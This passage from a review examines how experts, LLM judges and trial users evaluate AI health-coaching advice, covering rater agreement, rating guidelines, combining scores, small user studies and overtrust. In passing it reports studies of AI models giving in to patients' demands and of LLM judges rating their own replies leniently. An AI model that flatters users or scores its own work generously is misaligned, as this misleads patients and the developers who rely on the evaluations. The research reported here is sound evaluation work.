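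Taking the median can't explain the women's ratings, since each came from one person. For 120 women with different worries to be equally satisfied would be surprising, so an error in collecting or processing the data is also possible. Zhao and colleagues provide the ratings in supplementary files, which are worth checking before relying on the averages.

The lack of spread also affects the agreement statistics. The experts' panel ICC for completeness was 0.934, which counts as excellent, but it was calculated from both models' scores together. DeepSeek's answers all scored 3, while ChatGPT's averaged 4.68, and this gap accounts for about 86% of the variation in the final scores. The high ICC therefore mainly reflects agreement that ChatGPT's answers were more complete. This helps someone choose between the two models, but it is weak evidence that the experts would agree on which ChatGPT answers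 left out a warning sign.

When the same experts rated answers to 30 standard questions, most scores were high, and the ICC for safety was only 0.406 for the panel and 0.186 for a single expert. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the experts had trouble separating good answers from slightly better ones, and they treat these results as exploratory. A low ICC can mean that the raters are unreliable or that the answers are too similar. Researchers can find out which by adding some answers with known, serious mistakes and checking whether the raters catch them.

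### Why experts differ

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper from Google, that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. They give no data for this figure and don't explain whether it is the share of answers the physicians rated differently or the distance between their ratings on the scale.

In HealthBench, an OpenAI test, physicians judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians did better than that, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance,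 works out at just under 0.4. On questions where yes and no are equally common, 35% disagreement would be better than chance.

Experts disagree partly because the evidence is thin. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an AI feature for Fitbit users in which many general wellness and fitness answers had no corresponding guideline. Two careful clinicians could read the same small studies and reach different views on how much an extra hour of sleep would help a user's blood pressure.

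Experts' ratings also depend on local practice. A nurse whose clinic lends out blood-pressure monitors may think it careless that the app never asks for home readings, while a nurse whose patients rarely own a monitor may not notice. Experts may also interpret a vague rubric differently. "Is this advice safe?" could mean safe for Ruth or for most people her age, and safe if she follows it exactly or the way people usually do.

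Experts can also agree on the facts but differ on how serious a problem must be before they object. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in a set of health conversations and had four LLMs reply. Two independent clinicians then judged whether 50 of the replies handled the gap properly, for example by asking a question or expressing uncertainty. One clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47. These figures imply that they disagreed on 13 replies, 11 of which the stricter clinician rejected and the other accepted. Random errors would probably have split more evenly, so most of the disagreement seems to come from different thresholds.

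In the much larger HealthBench panel, consistent differences in how strict or lenient physicians are account for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. About 82% is specific to the case or unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but didn't rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that thin medical evidence isn't a main cause of disagreement, at least in HealthBench. However, missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it is still unexplained.

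How well experts agree also depends heavily on what they are judging. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and agreed closely on whether the AI had given in to the patient (kappa 0.94). In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health and agreed poorly (ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295). AI coaching requires both kinds of judgment. Experts can easily settle whether a plan exceeds a stated heart rate, but it is harder to settle whether the plan is encouraging enough for someone who feels low.

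### Guidelines, yes/no questions and training

Winslow and colleagues, who work at Google, tested whether better instructions make raters more consistent. Their evaluation framework, SHARP, covers safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Fifteen clinical raters assessed safety and clinical accuracy, and 18 generalists, all with at least a bachelor's degree, assessed everything except safety. The reliability experiment appears to have used only the generalists.

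| What the raters had | Median Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| No guidelines | 0.05 |
| Written guidelines | 0.75 |
| Likert scales | 0.21 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.28 |
| Guidelines but no training | 0.22 |
| Guidelines and training documents | 0.32 |
| Guidelines, training documents and practice with feedback | 0.80 |

The guidelines defined each term and gave examples of good and bad answers. Without them, the raters agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Agreement was much higher with the guidelines, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001).

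The evidence that yes/no questions improve agreement is much weaker. Researchers often recommend them over Likert scales because raters don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Agreement was slightly higher with them here, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.151). Yes/no questions also capture less information. The answer to "Could this advice cause harm?" is yes whether the harm is sore calves or a stroke, so raters still need separate questions on severity and likelihood.

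Training helped, but some of the reported results seem inconsistent. Raters with guidelines alone had a median alpha of 0.75 in one comparison and 0.22 in another, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two kinds of training had median alphas of 0.32 and 0.80, yet the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.849). Each training group apparently had only five alpha values, and one of the medians may be a misprint. The experiment supports giving raters guidelines and some training, but it doesn't show precisely how much either helps.

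This result also doesn't show that clinicians would become more consistent about safety, which the generalists didn't rate. Higher agreement doesn't mean the ratings are more accurate, either. Training teaches raters to apply the same standard, so if the training examples treat a missing medication warning as acceptable, well-trained raters will all accept it.

### Mistakes and useful disagreement

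Some disagreement is error, as when a tired clinician skips a sentence, misreads a dose or reverses the rating scale. Other disagreement gives developers information they need. For example, one of Ruth's five nurses may object to a target heart rate because she knows that beta blockers slow the heart, while the other four don't think of it. The four would be wrong, and a statistic that treats the fifth nurse as an outlier would mislead the developers.

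Experts can also disagree with good reason on both sides. One clinician might want the app to send everyone with broken sleep to a doctor, because that would catch more sleep apnoea. Another might object that this would fill waiting rooms with people who are only stressed. More training wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how many needless visits are worth one earlier diagnosis. The developers have to make that choice openly, preferably with the health services that would see the patients.

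To tell noise from principled disagreement, researchers can ask raters for their reasons and have them rate some answers again a few weeks later without seeing their first scores. A disagreement between two clinicians is at least partly noise if either contradicts their own earlier rating, and probably not noise if both stick to their ratings and can defend them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes the psychiatrists' low agreement to principled differences that better calibration could not resolve. That may be right, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

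The HealthBench results suggest another remedy for disagreement among raters. If they disagree because the case lacks information, researchers can add the person's age, medicines and symptoms and see whether they then agree. But a real user may leave out the same information, in which case the disagreement is a sign that the app should have asked a question before giving advice.

### Combining the ratings

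Averaging expert ratings works well when raters judge the same thing and make independent mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but it works badly for rare dangers. Suppose five nurses score one page of advice 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 for safety, and another page 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Both pages average 4.2, even though one nurse saw something alarming on the first. The median is even worse here, since it is 5 for the first page and 4 for the second.

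Averaging across criteria can also hide a serious failing. In *Think FAST* (Neary, Fulton and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rate conversations with Coach Iris, an AI coach for people in weight-loss treatment, on fidelity to good coaching, accuracy, safety and tone. The overall score used to be the average of these four ratings, but the team replaced it with a separate judgment so that reviewers can reject a conversation for one serious failing. The team also dropped a middle rating of "concerning", leaving only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and told reviewers to be strict when in doubt. These changes are sensible for safety, but the team had not yet tested whether reviewers using the system agree with each other.

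In adjudication, raters discuss their disagreements or pass them to another expert. The clinical raters of the Fitbit feature settled theirs in live discussions, and Neary and colleagues recommend a third reviewer to break ties. A tie-breaker who only votes adds one more opinion, whereas in a discussion the nurse who thought of the beta blocker can explain the problem and the others can check it. But raters may give in to the most senior or confident person. Researchers should keep the original ratings and calculate agreement from those, since ratings after a discussion are no longer independent.

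A stricter method counts an answer as unsafe if any rater flags it. For the two clinicians and their 100 answers, this gives a rate of 6%, although each clinician flagged only 3%. The rate tends to rise with every extra rater, so it is hard to interpret without the number of raters. But it preserves a single rater's warning, which an average would hide. Because this method counts summaries rather than ratings, it would also have clarified what was being counted in the "17% of summaries" in which physicians saw potential harm from Google's health agent.

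For safety, it is probably best for raters to work alone first and then discuss every answer that any of them flagged. The researchers can then report, for example, that six answers raised a concern and that, after discussion, both clinicians considered two of them dangerous. Averages are still fine for tone or readability, where one unhappy rater matters less.

### LLM judges

Expert ratings take a lot of clinicians' time, so developers increasingly use LLM judges. A judge receives the question, the answer and a rubric, and sometimes a guideline or a reference answer. It can rate thousands of answers for a fraction of what clinicians would cost.

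*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often had moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that agreement varied a lot between tasks. LLM judges may favour the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent answers with weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Blinding and controlling answer length can reduce these biases, as they can with human experts.

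*Advancing health coaching* (2024), an early test in coaching, showed that an AI judge can match experts on some criteria but not others. It used clients' questions about sleep and human coaches' replies to them. Llama 2, a small open model, answered the same questions after looking up relevant documents. Experts, lay users and GPT-4 then rated both sets of replies. GPT-4 gave higher scores than the experts for readability, helpfulness and empathy, but its scores for accuracy and likelihood of harm were similar to theirs.

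GPT-4 and the experts gave similar harm scores overall, but this doesn't show that they rated the same replies as harmful. The two clinicians in the earlier example each flagged 3% of answers but never flagged the same one. Questions about sleep may also produce few harmful replies, so all raters would tend to give low harm scores. The researchers checked how well the human raters agreed with each other on only ten question-and-answer pairs, so the human ratings used to evaluate GPT-4 were themselves uncertain.

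The models in that study are old, but newer judges also do better on some criteria than others. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped only a little. The paper concludes that developers should check a judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be poor at judging safety.

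LLM judges agreed more closely with experts in some studies. In SycoEval-EM, the majority vote of three LLM judges matched each physician's view of whether the AI had given in, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of LLMs agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. However, the jury's kappa for safety was only 0.33, and the second human panel rated just 30 cases, compared with the jury's 300. Because expert panels also disagree with each other, developers should compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement among themselves, not to perfect agreement.

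High percentage agreement can be as misleading for an LLM judge as for a clinician. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an LLM judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. If the annotators had passed about 95% of the items, a judge that passed everything would have done as well. The clearest example is in *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of AI-written case reports, where clinicians and the LLM judge both passed all 30 outputs when checking for made-up content. The paper counts this as perfect agreement, but kappa is undefined here because its formula becomes zero divided by zero. Because the sample contained no failures, the test couldn't show whether the judge would notice one.

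The most worrying safety evidence comes from the conversations with missing information. Afrasyab had four recent LLMs judge the same 50 replies as the clinicians. The LLMs approved between 66% and 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the more lenient one 70%. Only GPT-5.5 clearly approved too many by the more lenient clinician's standard. The choice of judge also affected which model looked safest. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies to all 50 shortened conversations as overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%.

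This is a small study, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so a confident reply to them wasn't always a mistake. But the judges were more lenient on the clinical questions that did lack information. This leniency matters because Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest using several AI checks to clear low-risk answers automatically, so that clinicians see only the doubtful ones. In Afrasyab's sample, all four judges approved 31 replies, of which the stricter clinician rejected eight and the more lenient one rejected five. If unanimous approval had cleared replies automatically, no clinician would have seen any of the 31. Developers who use such a rule also need clinicians to check a random sample of the cleared answers.

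## Trial sessions with potential users

Experts can't tell how people without their training will respond to AI advice, so developers also test it with potential users. The makers of Ruth's app might invite 16 people with high blood pressure to use it for an hour each while a researcher watches. The makers would learn where people get confused and what they like, but not whether anyone sleeps better three months later.

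Developers can interview people before building anything, watch them use a prototype (an early working version), or have them play the part of a user. Most studies also include a questionnaire, which turns opinions into numbers researchers can compare. Researchers often analyze interview and session transcripts using thematic analysis, labeling passages with short codes and then grouping similar codes into themes.

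### Interviews before design

Developers can use early interviews to find out what people need and what would put them off, while the design is still easy to change. Meywirth, Janson and Söllner (2025), in *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, interviewed eight people aged 25 to 34 who were interested in using an LLM to improve their fitness or diet. Each saw a sample coaching conversation written by ChatGPT.

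One participant asked for a very strict coach, while others wanted a positive and constructive one. All of them wanted to stay in control, including one who saw no problem with soft drinks and didn't want a coach to bring them up. A participant with lactose intolerance pointed out that a coach shouldn't suggest cottage cheese for protein. Another wanted humans to monitor the system because somebody asking for diet advice might have an eating disorder.

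Meywirth and colleagues drew 48 categories from the interviews and grouped them into 11 themes, then into five broader dimensions. The categories show a range of views but not how common each one is. The team recruited participants through its own professional and personal network. It lists the small sample and narrow age range as limitations, and the oldest participant was 24 years younger than Ruth.

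Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *GPTCoach*, interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential recipients of coaching before they built an LLM coach for exercise. The professionals included coaches, personal trainers and a physical therapist, and the potential recipients ranged from sedentary office workers to a college athlete. The professionals said that they help clients find their own solutions rather than handing them out. One pointed out that a client who is told to go to a pool may not have access to one. Among the potential recipients, a former competitive skater felt that half of herself had gone missing since she became a mother, an obstacle that step counts would not reveal.

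The team turned the interviews into three design rules: let the user lead, fit the advice to the user's circumstances, and don't judge. But people's expectations of a system they have never used can be a poor guide to how it should behave. For example, professionals who avoided giving solutions themselves tended to imagine that an AI coach would provide them.

In *A Behavioral Science-Informed Agentic Workflow for Personalized Nutrition Coaching*, Yang, Garcia and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with conditions such as type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity, and had them talk to two simple LLM coaches during the interview, one supportive and one assertive. A few liked the assertive coach, but most preferred the supportive one, so the team gave its nutrition coach the same manner. A first conversation can show which style people find more comfortable, but the study did not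 measure which style would get people to eat better.

### Supervised sessions

In a supervised session, researchers watch people use a working prototype and can step in if it goes wrong. Jörke and colleagues chose this design partly for safety, because the LLM behind GPTCoach could give unpredictable answers. In an initial pilot test with two health experts and four other people, they found that the coach made too little use of people's health data, so they changed nearly all of its prompts.

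The main study had 16 participants aged 21 to 71. Each uploaded three months of data from an iPhone, and in some cases an Apple Watch, then chatted with GPTCoach in a one-hour session. As they read and typed, they told the researcher what they were thinking. Afterwards they answered open questions and filled in a questionnaire.

Participants gave GPTCoach an average score of 4.8 out of 5 both for making them feel supported and for making them comfortable sharing concerns. They gave lower scores to its use of their data (3.9) and the new insights it gave them (3.7).

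Participants' think-aloud comments revealed more specific problems. GPTCoach sometimes confused people by showing a chart without mentioning it. It also tended to treat the data as fact, so when a reading was wrong, the conversation could drift to the error and people lost trust. One participant found the coach's questions "rapid fire" and a little overwhelming. Some wanted a more detailed plan, while others, especially older or less active people, were happy with general advice.

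Despite the trouble with data, participants still rated the advice 4.6 for personalisation. Jörke and colleagues suggest that a coach's attention to users' circumstances may matter more to them than its use of their data. Participants may also have been unable to tell how much better the advice would have been if GPTCoach had used the data well. The rating alone would have given a developer little reason to fix the charts.

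Jörke and colleagues name the lack of long-term follow-up as a main limitation, and say that GPTCoach needs more work before people can use it safely without supervision. They also acknowledge that their 16 participants were not typical. All lived in the United States, owned iPhones and had some education beyond school, and 15 already wanted to become more active. The team recruited partly through personal connections and former research participants.

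Yang and colleagues ran a smaller session with their finished nutrition coach, which consists of two LLM agents. The first asks questions until it can match the person's main difficulty to one of 28 barriers, such as being too tired from other decisions to think about cooking. The second then suggests ways to get around that barrier. Six people used the coach once, and five agreed that it had helped them recognise what was stopping them from being healthier. All six strongly agreed that the advice felt personal, and all said they felt more motivated.

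These six came from the 16 people who had helped the team choose the coach's manner, so the coach had partly been built to their taste. The study paid participants $100 an hour, and all its authors worked for Verily, the company behind the coach, and owned shares in it. The participants may have been sincere, but people who had not helped shape the coach might like it less. Six people are also too few for a precise estimate. If five of six randomly chosen users agree with a statement, the share of all users who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

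To cover more situations, the team had another LLM play patients. It wrote short descriptions of people with particular barriers, based on the 16 interviews, and then talked to the coach as these people. Two behavioural scientists each rated 30 of the conversations. One judged that the coach had found the right barrier in 27 of them, and the other in 28. Their average scores for personalisation, practicality and empathy were between 4.17 and 4.79. They were less satisfied with the coach's thoroughness. One found that it had covered all the main tactics in 21 conversations, and the other in 27. They agreed about the barrier in 80% of the ten conversations that both rated.

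The simulation doesn't make up for the small user study, because no real person took part in the conversations the experts rated. The simulated patients were also unusually easy to diagnose. The team kept only the 153 of 187 descriptions in which a third LLM rated the barrier clear, realistic and complete. A real person may have several barriers at once, or may blame a lack of time when the real problem is that they hate cooking. Yang and colleagues call for larger and longer studies with more varied participants, and for monitoring the AI for false statements.

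### Role play

When participants bring their own problems to a session, one coach may look better only because its participants brought easier ones. Role play reduces this risk by giving everyone the same starting point. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a test of Aimi, an LLM coach that uses motivational interviewing, in which 18 adults in Singapore pretended to be physically inactive.

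Each participant had three text conversations of about 20 minutes, one each with Aimi, a human coach and a rule-based agent that followed a script and offered ready-made replies to click on. The human coach was a novice from the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. The researchers didn't tell participants which coach was which. An expert in motivational interviewing then sorted what the coaches and participants said in all the transcripts into categories such as open questions and reflections, in which a coach restates or interprets what the participant has said.

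| Median result | Aimi | Novice human | Rule-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Reflections that added meaning | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Participant's statements that favoured change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Expert's overall rating of the coach, out of 7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

By these measures, Aimi did about as well as the novice, and both did somewhat better than the script. The third row looks like Aimi's clearest success, because motivational interviewing tries to draw out such statements. But the participants were playing a part, and 12 of the 18 already met the guidelines for physical activity. People who already exercise can easily act persuaded, and those who have avoided exercise for years may be much harder to persuade.

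Participants' own ratings did not differ significantly between the three coaches, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference. In their comments, participants described Aimi as responsive and fluent, but several disliked its reflections, even though these raise a coach's score under the coding scheme. "The coach repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me," one said. Others were frustrated that Aimi answered requests for advice with more questions.

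The difference in response speed made the comparison with the human coach less fair. Aimi typically replied in about five seconds and the human coach in 38, and some participants lost interest while they waited. The delay also made it easy to guess which coach was human. A faster typist with the same coaching skills might have scored higher.

The Aimi researchers call their comparisons exploratory because participants were role-playing, the sample was small and young, and only one person coded the conversations. They recruited through their research centre's chat forum and mailing lists, and couldn't fully randomise the order of the conversations. The coder noticed no unsafe advice, but the study did not test safety systematically. Because participants played an invented inactive person, medication, chest pain or an old knee injury would come up only if they thought to include it.

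### How many people it takes to find a problem

Sixteen people, or even six, can be enough to find many of the faults in a design. Suppose that a confusing button would trip up a share p of all users, and that a researcher watches n people separately. Each person has a 1 − p chance of getting past the button without trouble, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person reveals the problem is therefore:

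chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People tested | Problem affects 31% of users | Affects 10% | Affects 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 41% | 5% |
| 15 | over 99% | 79% | 14% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 18% |

The 31% comes from Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. They analysed 11 studies of software and telephone services, in which researchers either observed users or had specialists inspect the design. On average, each additional user or specialist had a 31% chance of revealing a given problem that nobody had found yet. Nielsen (2000) built on this work in an article that made five-person tests popular. Five people will probably reveal most of the common problems, and the developers can then fix those and test again with five new people. This usually teaches them more than watching 15 people run into the same problem.

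In Nielsen and Landauer's data, one person's chance of revealing a typical problem varied widely around the average, from 12% in one study to 58% in another. At 12%, five people have only a 47% chance of revealing the problem. The 12% came from a study of an office suite with a word processor, a spreadsheet and other programs. Fifteen people found 145 problems in it, but 76 of these were found by only one person each, which suggests that more remained. An AI coach that can discuss anything from sleep to knee pain is probably more like the office suite than a simple telephone menu.

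The formula also assumes that everybody does the same tasks. According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, five people reveal about 85% of the problems in a given set of tasks, counting only those that affect at least 31% of users, and the calculation doesn't suit open-ended exploration. Conversations with an LLM are very open-ended. Two people may ask the same question in different words and get different answers, so the second may never see the fault that confused the first.

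Nielsen and Landauer note that a session reveals a problem only if the user runs into it and the researcher recognises it. When Ruth sees her recovery score of 82 and concludes that her blood pressure is under control, she looks like a satisfied user, so a researcher could miss her mistake. If 30% of users misread the score this way and a researcher notices only one case in five, each session has a 6% chance of exposing the mistake (the effective p), and five sessions have a 27% chance. Researchers can improve those odds by asking users to explain in their own words what the score means and what they would do next.

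In health coaching, severe problems may be no easier to spot than minor ones, because the worst outcome may follow a session that went smoothly, as when a user goes home and halves a tablet. Nielsen and Landauer cite earlier research in which user tests were much more likely to reveal severe problems than minor ones. In ordinary software, though, a severe problem tends to stop people from finishing their task, which is hard to miss.

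The recommended number of participants depends on how varied the users are and what the test is for. Nielsen suggests three or four people from each group when there are two groups, and three from each when there are more, because different groups share many of the same problems. In its guidance on human factors (how people use devices), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 people from each user group for the final test of a medical device. If the makers of Ruth's app split their 16 participants evenly between people who do and don't take blood-pressure tablets, each group would have eight, which is more than enough to find common faults but well below the FDA's figure.

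### Why the ratings are so high

The study with the most participants also had the most enthusiastic ones. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* (Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for preventing childhood obesity with 121 mothers in Japan. Each mother first used a "digital twin", a model that forecasts how a person may change. It showed her an image of her child in the future, with the predicted risk of being overweight at several ages. She then chatted with an LLM about nutrition for up to five minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Each session took 15 to 20 minutes.

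Of the 121 mothers, 114 gave the highest possible score when asked whether the chat had made them intend to change, and the average score was 4.93 out of 5. The mothers had typed 1.8 messages each on average.

The mothers' intentions to change are only a proxy for actual change, and they are especially hard to interpret here. The study had no control group and didn't ask about intentions beforehand, so some mothers may have already been planning to change. Others may have reacted to the forecast, which in one example put a child's risk at around 90%. The screen was meant to show how better diet and more exercise would lower the risk, but the published model behind it has no inputs for either, so a mother could have formed a sincere intention in response to a wrong forecast.

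The mothers were less enthusiastic about questions that involved more commitment. Their willingness to pay for a 30-minute consultation averaged 3.60, and their willingness to use an app that gives feedback on disease risk averaged 3.27. These answers are consistent with the 4.93, since a person can intend to cook more vegetables without wanting to pay for a consultation. But they show that the mothers didn't give high scores to every question.

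Nearly everybody scored at the top of the scale, so the study also couldn't show what made the chat work. Mothers who received empathic replies had an average intention score of 4.96, compared with 4.79 for the others, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.105). Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect, as well as that their questionnaire was unvalidated and that they didn't record how many people declined to take part.

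Several features of trial sessions push ratings up. Volunteers tend to like the idea already; nearly all of GPTCoach's participants, for example, wanted to exercise more. They may also be polite, particularly when the researcher who built the system is sitting beside them. A personal coach that answers at once can be exciting the first time, and one session is too short for it to become repetitive or forget what the user said last week. The studies don't show how much each of these matters. Participants were less enthusiastic in the Aimi study, where Aimi's median scores on the five-point questions ranged from 3.6 to 4.0. It may be relevant that half of them used chatbots daily or almost daily and that all of them tried three coaches in a row.

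People can rate advice honestly and carefully and still misjudge whether it is correct. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI system the others, and physicians had checked the AI's answers for accuracy. Participants considered the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and tended to say they would follow the inaccurate advice.

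This is a serious problem for any study that treats trust as a sign of quality. If people trust wrong answers about as much as a doctor's, a trust score of 4.6 could reflect good or bad advice. Researchers can design a better test by following the experiment's example: include some answers they know to be wrong, check whether trust falls, and correct the errors before participants leave. A drop in trust when a health coach gives bad advice would be a more useful result than a high average score.

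However, the participants were judging scenarios that weren't their own. For the questionnaire in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, they had to imagine putting each question to their own doctor and then say whether they would follow the advice, look for more information or seek medical attention. Picturing a doctor may have made the answers seem more trustworthy. People with a real symptom might be more careful because they have something to lose, and they might notice that an answer doesn't fit their medical history. But they might also be frightened and accept the first answer that calms them. The experiment can't show which of these effects would be stronger, so it doesn't measure how often patients follow bad advice at home.

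Low ratings are easier to interpret than high ones, because if volunteers who like the idea and want to be polite still complain, there is probably a real problem. Having the same people compare two versions can also be useful, since politeness and enthusiasm should raise both scores. The preference for a supportive nutrition coach is therefore better evidence than the six participants' praise for the finished coach.

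### What only users can tell developers

The most valuable results of trial sessions are usually the needs and misunderstandings that no expert thought of, rather than the ratings, which a sceptic might dismiss as compliments. A single participant can be enough to reveal such a need or misunderstanding.

In the GPTCoach study, one participant told the coach that they didn't use their phone to track steps, and the coach then ignored their step data. Without that remark, a clinician reading the same data might have wrongly concluded that the participant was inactive. Another participant had stopped seeing a doctor who called her morbidly obese when, by her own account, she was about 20 pounds overweight. She found GPTCoach unthreatening by comparison. For someone like her, the realistic alternative to an AI coach may be no professional help at all, and an expert who compares the coach with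 a good doctor's visit would miss this.

One participant is enough to show that a need exists, but estimating how common it is takes many more, so small samples suit the early stages of design. Findings about needs and misunderstandings also stay relevant longer than test scores. GPTCoach, Aimi and the nutrition coach all ran on models that are now old, so current systems may not make the same mistakes. But future systems will still have users who are lactose intolerant, leave their phones at home or dislike hearing their own sentences repeated.

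Researchers learn more from a session if participants complete a task as well as give ratings. They could ask people who take blood-pressure tablets to read a week of advice from Ruth's app and then plan the next day, including when they would take their tablet and what would make them stop exercising. If one of them says that a recovery score of 82 means the tablet is no longer necessary, the developers have found a dangerous misunderstanding before release. They can rename or remove the score, but they then need to test the change on new people, because the first participants now know what the score means.

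## Where experts and users judge the same advice differently

Experts and potential users usually judge different systems in different studies, so a gap between their scores could come from differences in the systems or the questions as easily as from the people. The comparison is fairer when both groups judge the same system, as they did in two related Google studies and one Dutch study. Google lists both of its studies among the research behind its Fitbit health coach.

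### Five coaches and 31 users

For *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) built five LLM coaches that differed in how they held a conversation. Each of 31 people talked to all five, for a total of 155 conversations. According to Heydari and colleagues, participants chose a problem they could relate to, such as sleeping badly under stress or wanting to lose weight without giving up ice cream. They opened every conversation with the same sentence and tried to give each coach the same details. They didn't know which coach was which, and the order varied from person to person. They filled in a questionnaire after each conversation and ranked the coaches at the end.

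Users ranked the Expert-Interrogative coach last. In pilot tests, Heydari and colleagues found that LLM coaches could keep asking questions without ever giving advice, while others gave advice before they knew enough. Users cared most about whether a coach understood their goal, their reasons for it and the obstacles they faced. Without that understanding, an encouraging tone could make things worse because the coach seemed to be "going through the motions".

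Srinivas and colleagues then compared the users' judgments with those of health experts and an LLM judge. Users and experts agreed most on usability (coefficient 0.52) and less on the other dimensions, including goal setting. That may be because anyone reading a transcript can see that a conversation is clumsy, but only the user knows whether they care about the resulting goal. Like the experts, the LLM judge is reading about someone else's problem, so agreement between them can't show that either has captured what users thought.

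### The same conversations, read by coaching experts

Heydari and colleagues looked more closely at two of the five coaches. The baseline was Gemini with a short instruction to be a helpful health assistant, continue the coach's side of the conversation and be concise. The specialised coach used the same model with long instructions based on motivational interviewing, plus separate steps for deciding when to recommend something and when to finish. Three health experts read the users' conversations without knowing which coach was which, and answered mostly the same questions as the users had. The 31 users were the same people as in *Substance over Style*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about what users like.

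Both groups preferred the specialised coach. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average lead was 3.5 points among users and 10.2 among experts. The user average covers eight measures and the expert average covers 18, so part of the difference could come from the experts' ten extra measures. The table shows the specialised coach's lead on the eight shared measures, although the experts answered an additional question for two of them.

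| Lead of the specialised coach, in points | Users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | +11.0 | +11.5 |
| Exploring behaviour change and motivation | +8.7 | +12.8 |
| Understanding the user and giving useful answers | +7.4 | +12.8 |
| Handling feedback | +5.4 | +11.0 |
| Working alliance | +3.1 | +8.5 |
| Building confidence | +2.9 | +11.3 |
| Setting an attainable goal that suits the user | +2.4 | +9.4 |
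| Setting up ways to measure progress | −12.6 | −3.6 |
| **Average** | **+3.5** | **+9.2** |

The experts' lead shrinks only from 10.2 to 9.2 points, so the extra measures explain little of the gap. Experts and users agreed almost exactly about conversation flow. They also agreed that the baseline was better at setting up ways to measure progress, though this bothered users much more.

When experts and users ranked the coaches, they differed most on what Heydari and colleagues call user empowerment. On this theme, 15 of 31 users (48.4%) ranked the specialised coach above the baseline, while experts did so in 65 of 93 comparisons (69.9%). On each of the other five themes, the two groups' figures were within 11 percentage points of each other.

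Neither figure is precise. With only 31 users, the share of similar people who would prefer the specialised coach could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 65%. The experts' 93 choices came from three people who each compared the same 31 pairs of conversations. The wording of the question matters more than the sample. Users said which coach had best encouraged them and made them feel more confident, while experts said which had best done this for the user. An expert reading the transcript is poorly placed to correct a user who says a coach didn't make her more confident.

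The experts also favoured the specialised coach mostly for its coaching skill. When choosing which coach gave the best health recommendation, they picked the specialised one 53.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.506).

### Experts who helped to write the test

The three experts already had a connection to the project, as they were among 11 experts the team interviewed before designing the coach. From those interviews, the team identified six themes in what a good coach should do, such as listening actively and asking about constraints. It based the specialised coach's instructions on these themes and then used them to evaluate the coach. The team's health coach experts also developed nine of the rating questions, with examples of good and bad coaching.

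The experts could still recognise their own ideas in a transcript when the coaches' names were hidden. Someone who has told a design team that coaches should ask about constraints before giving advice will naturally rate a coach that does so highly. The experts also agreed fairly well with each other (ICCs of 0.69 and 0.79), as can be expected of people who helped shape the standard they were applying.

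The ratings are still useful, because Heydari and colleagues wanted to check that the coach followed the methods the experts had described, and the experts were well placed to judge that. The ratings are much weaker evidence that those methods are the right ones, or that a coach from another tradition would approve. Some of the difference between 3.5 and 10.2 points may also reflect the experts' part in the design. A panel of coaches who had never spoken to the team could show how much.

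### Coaches and stand-in users

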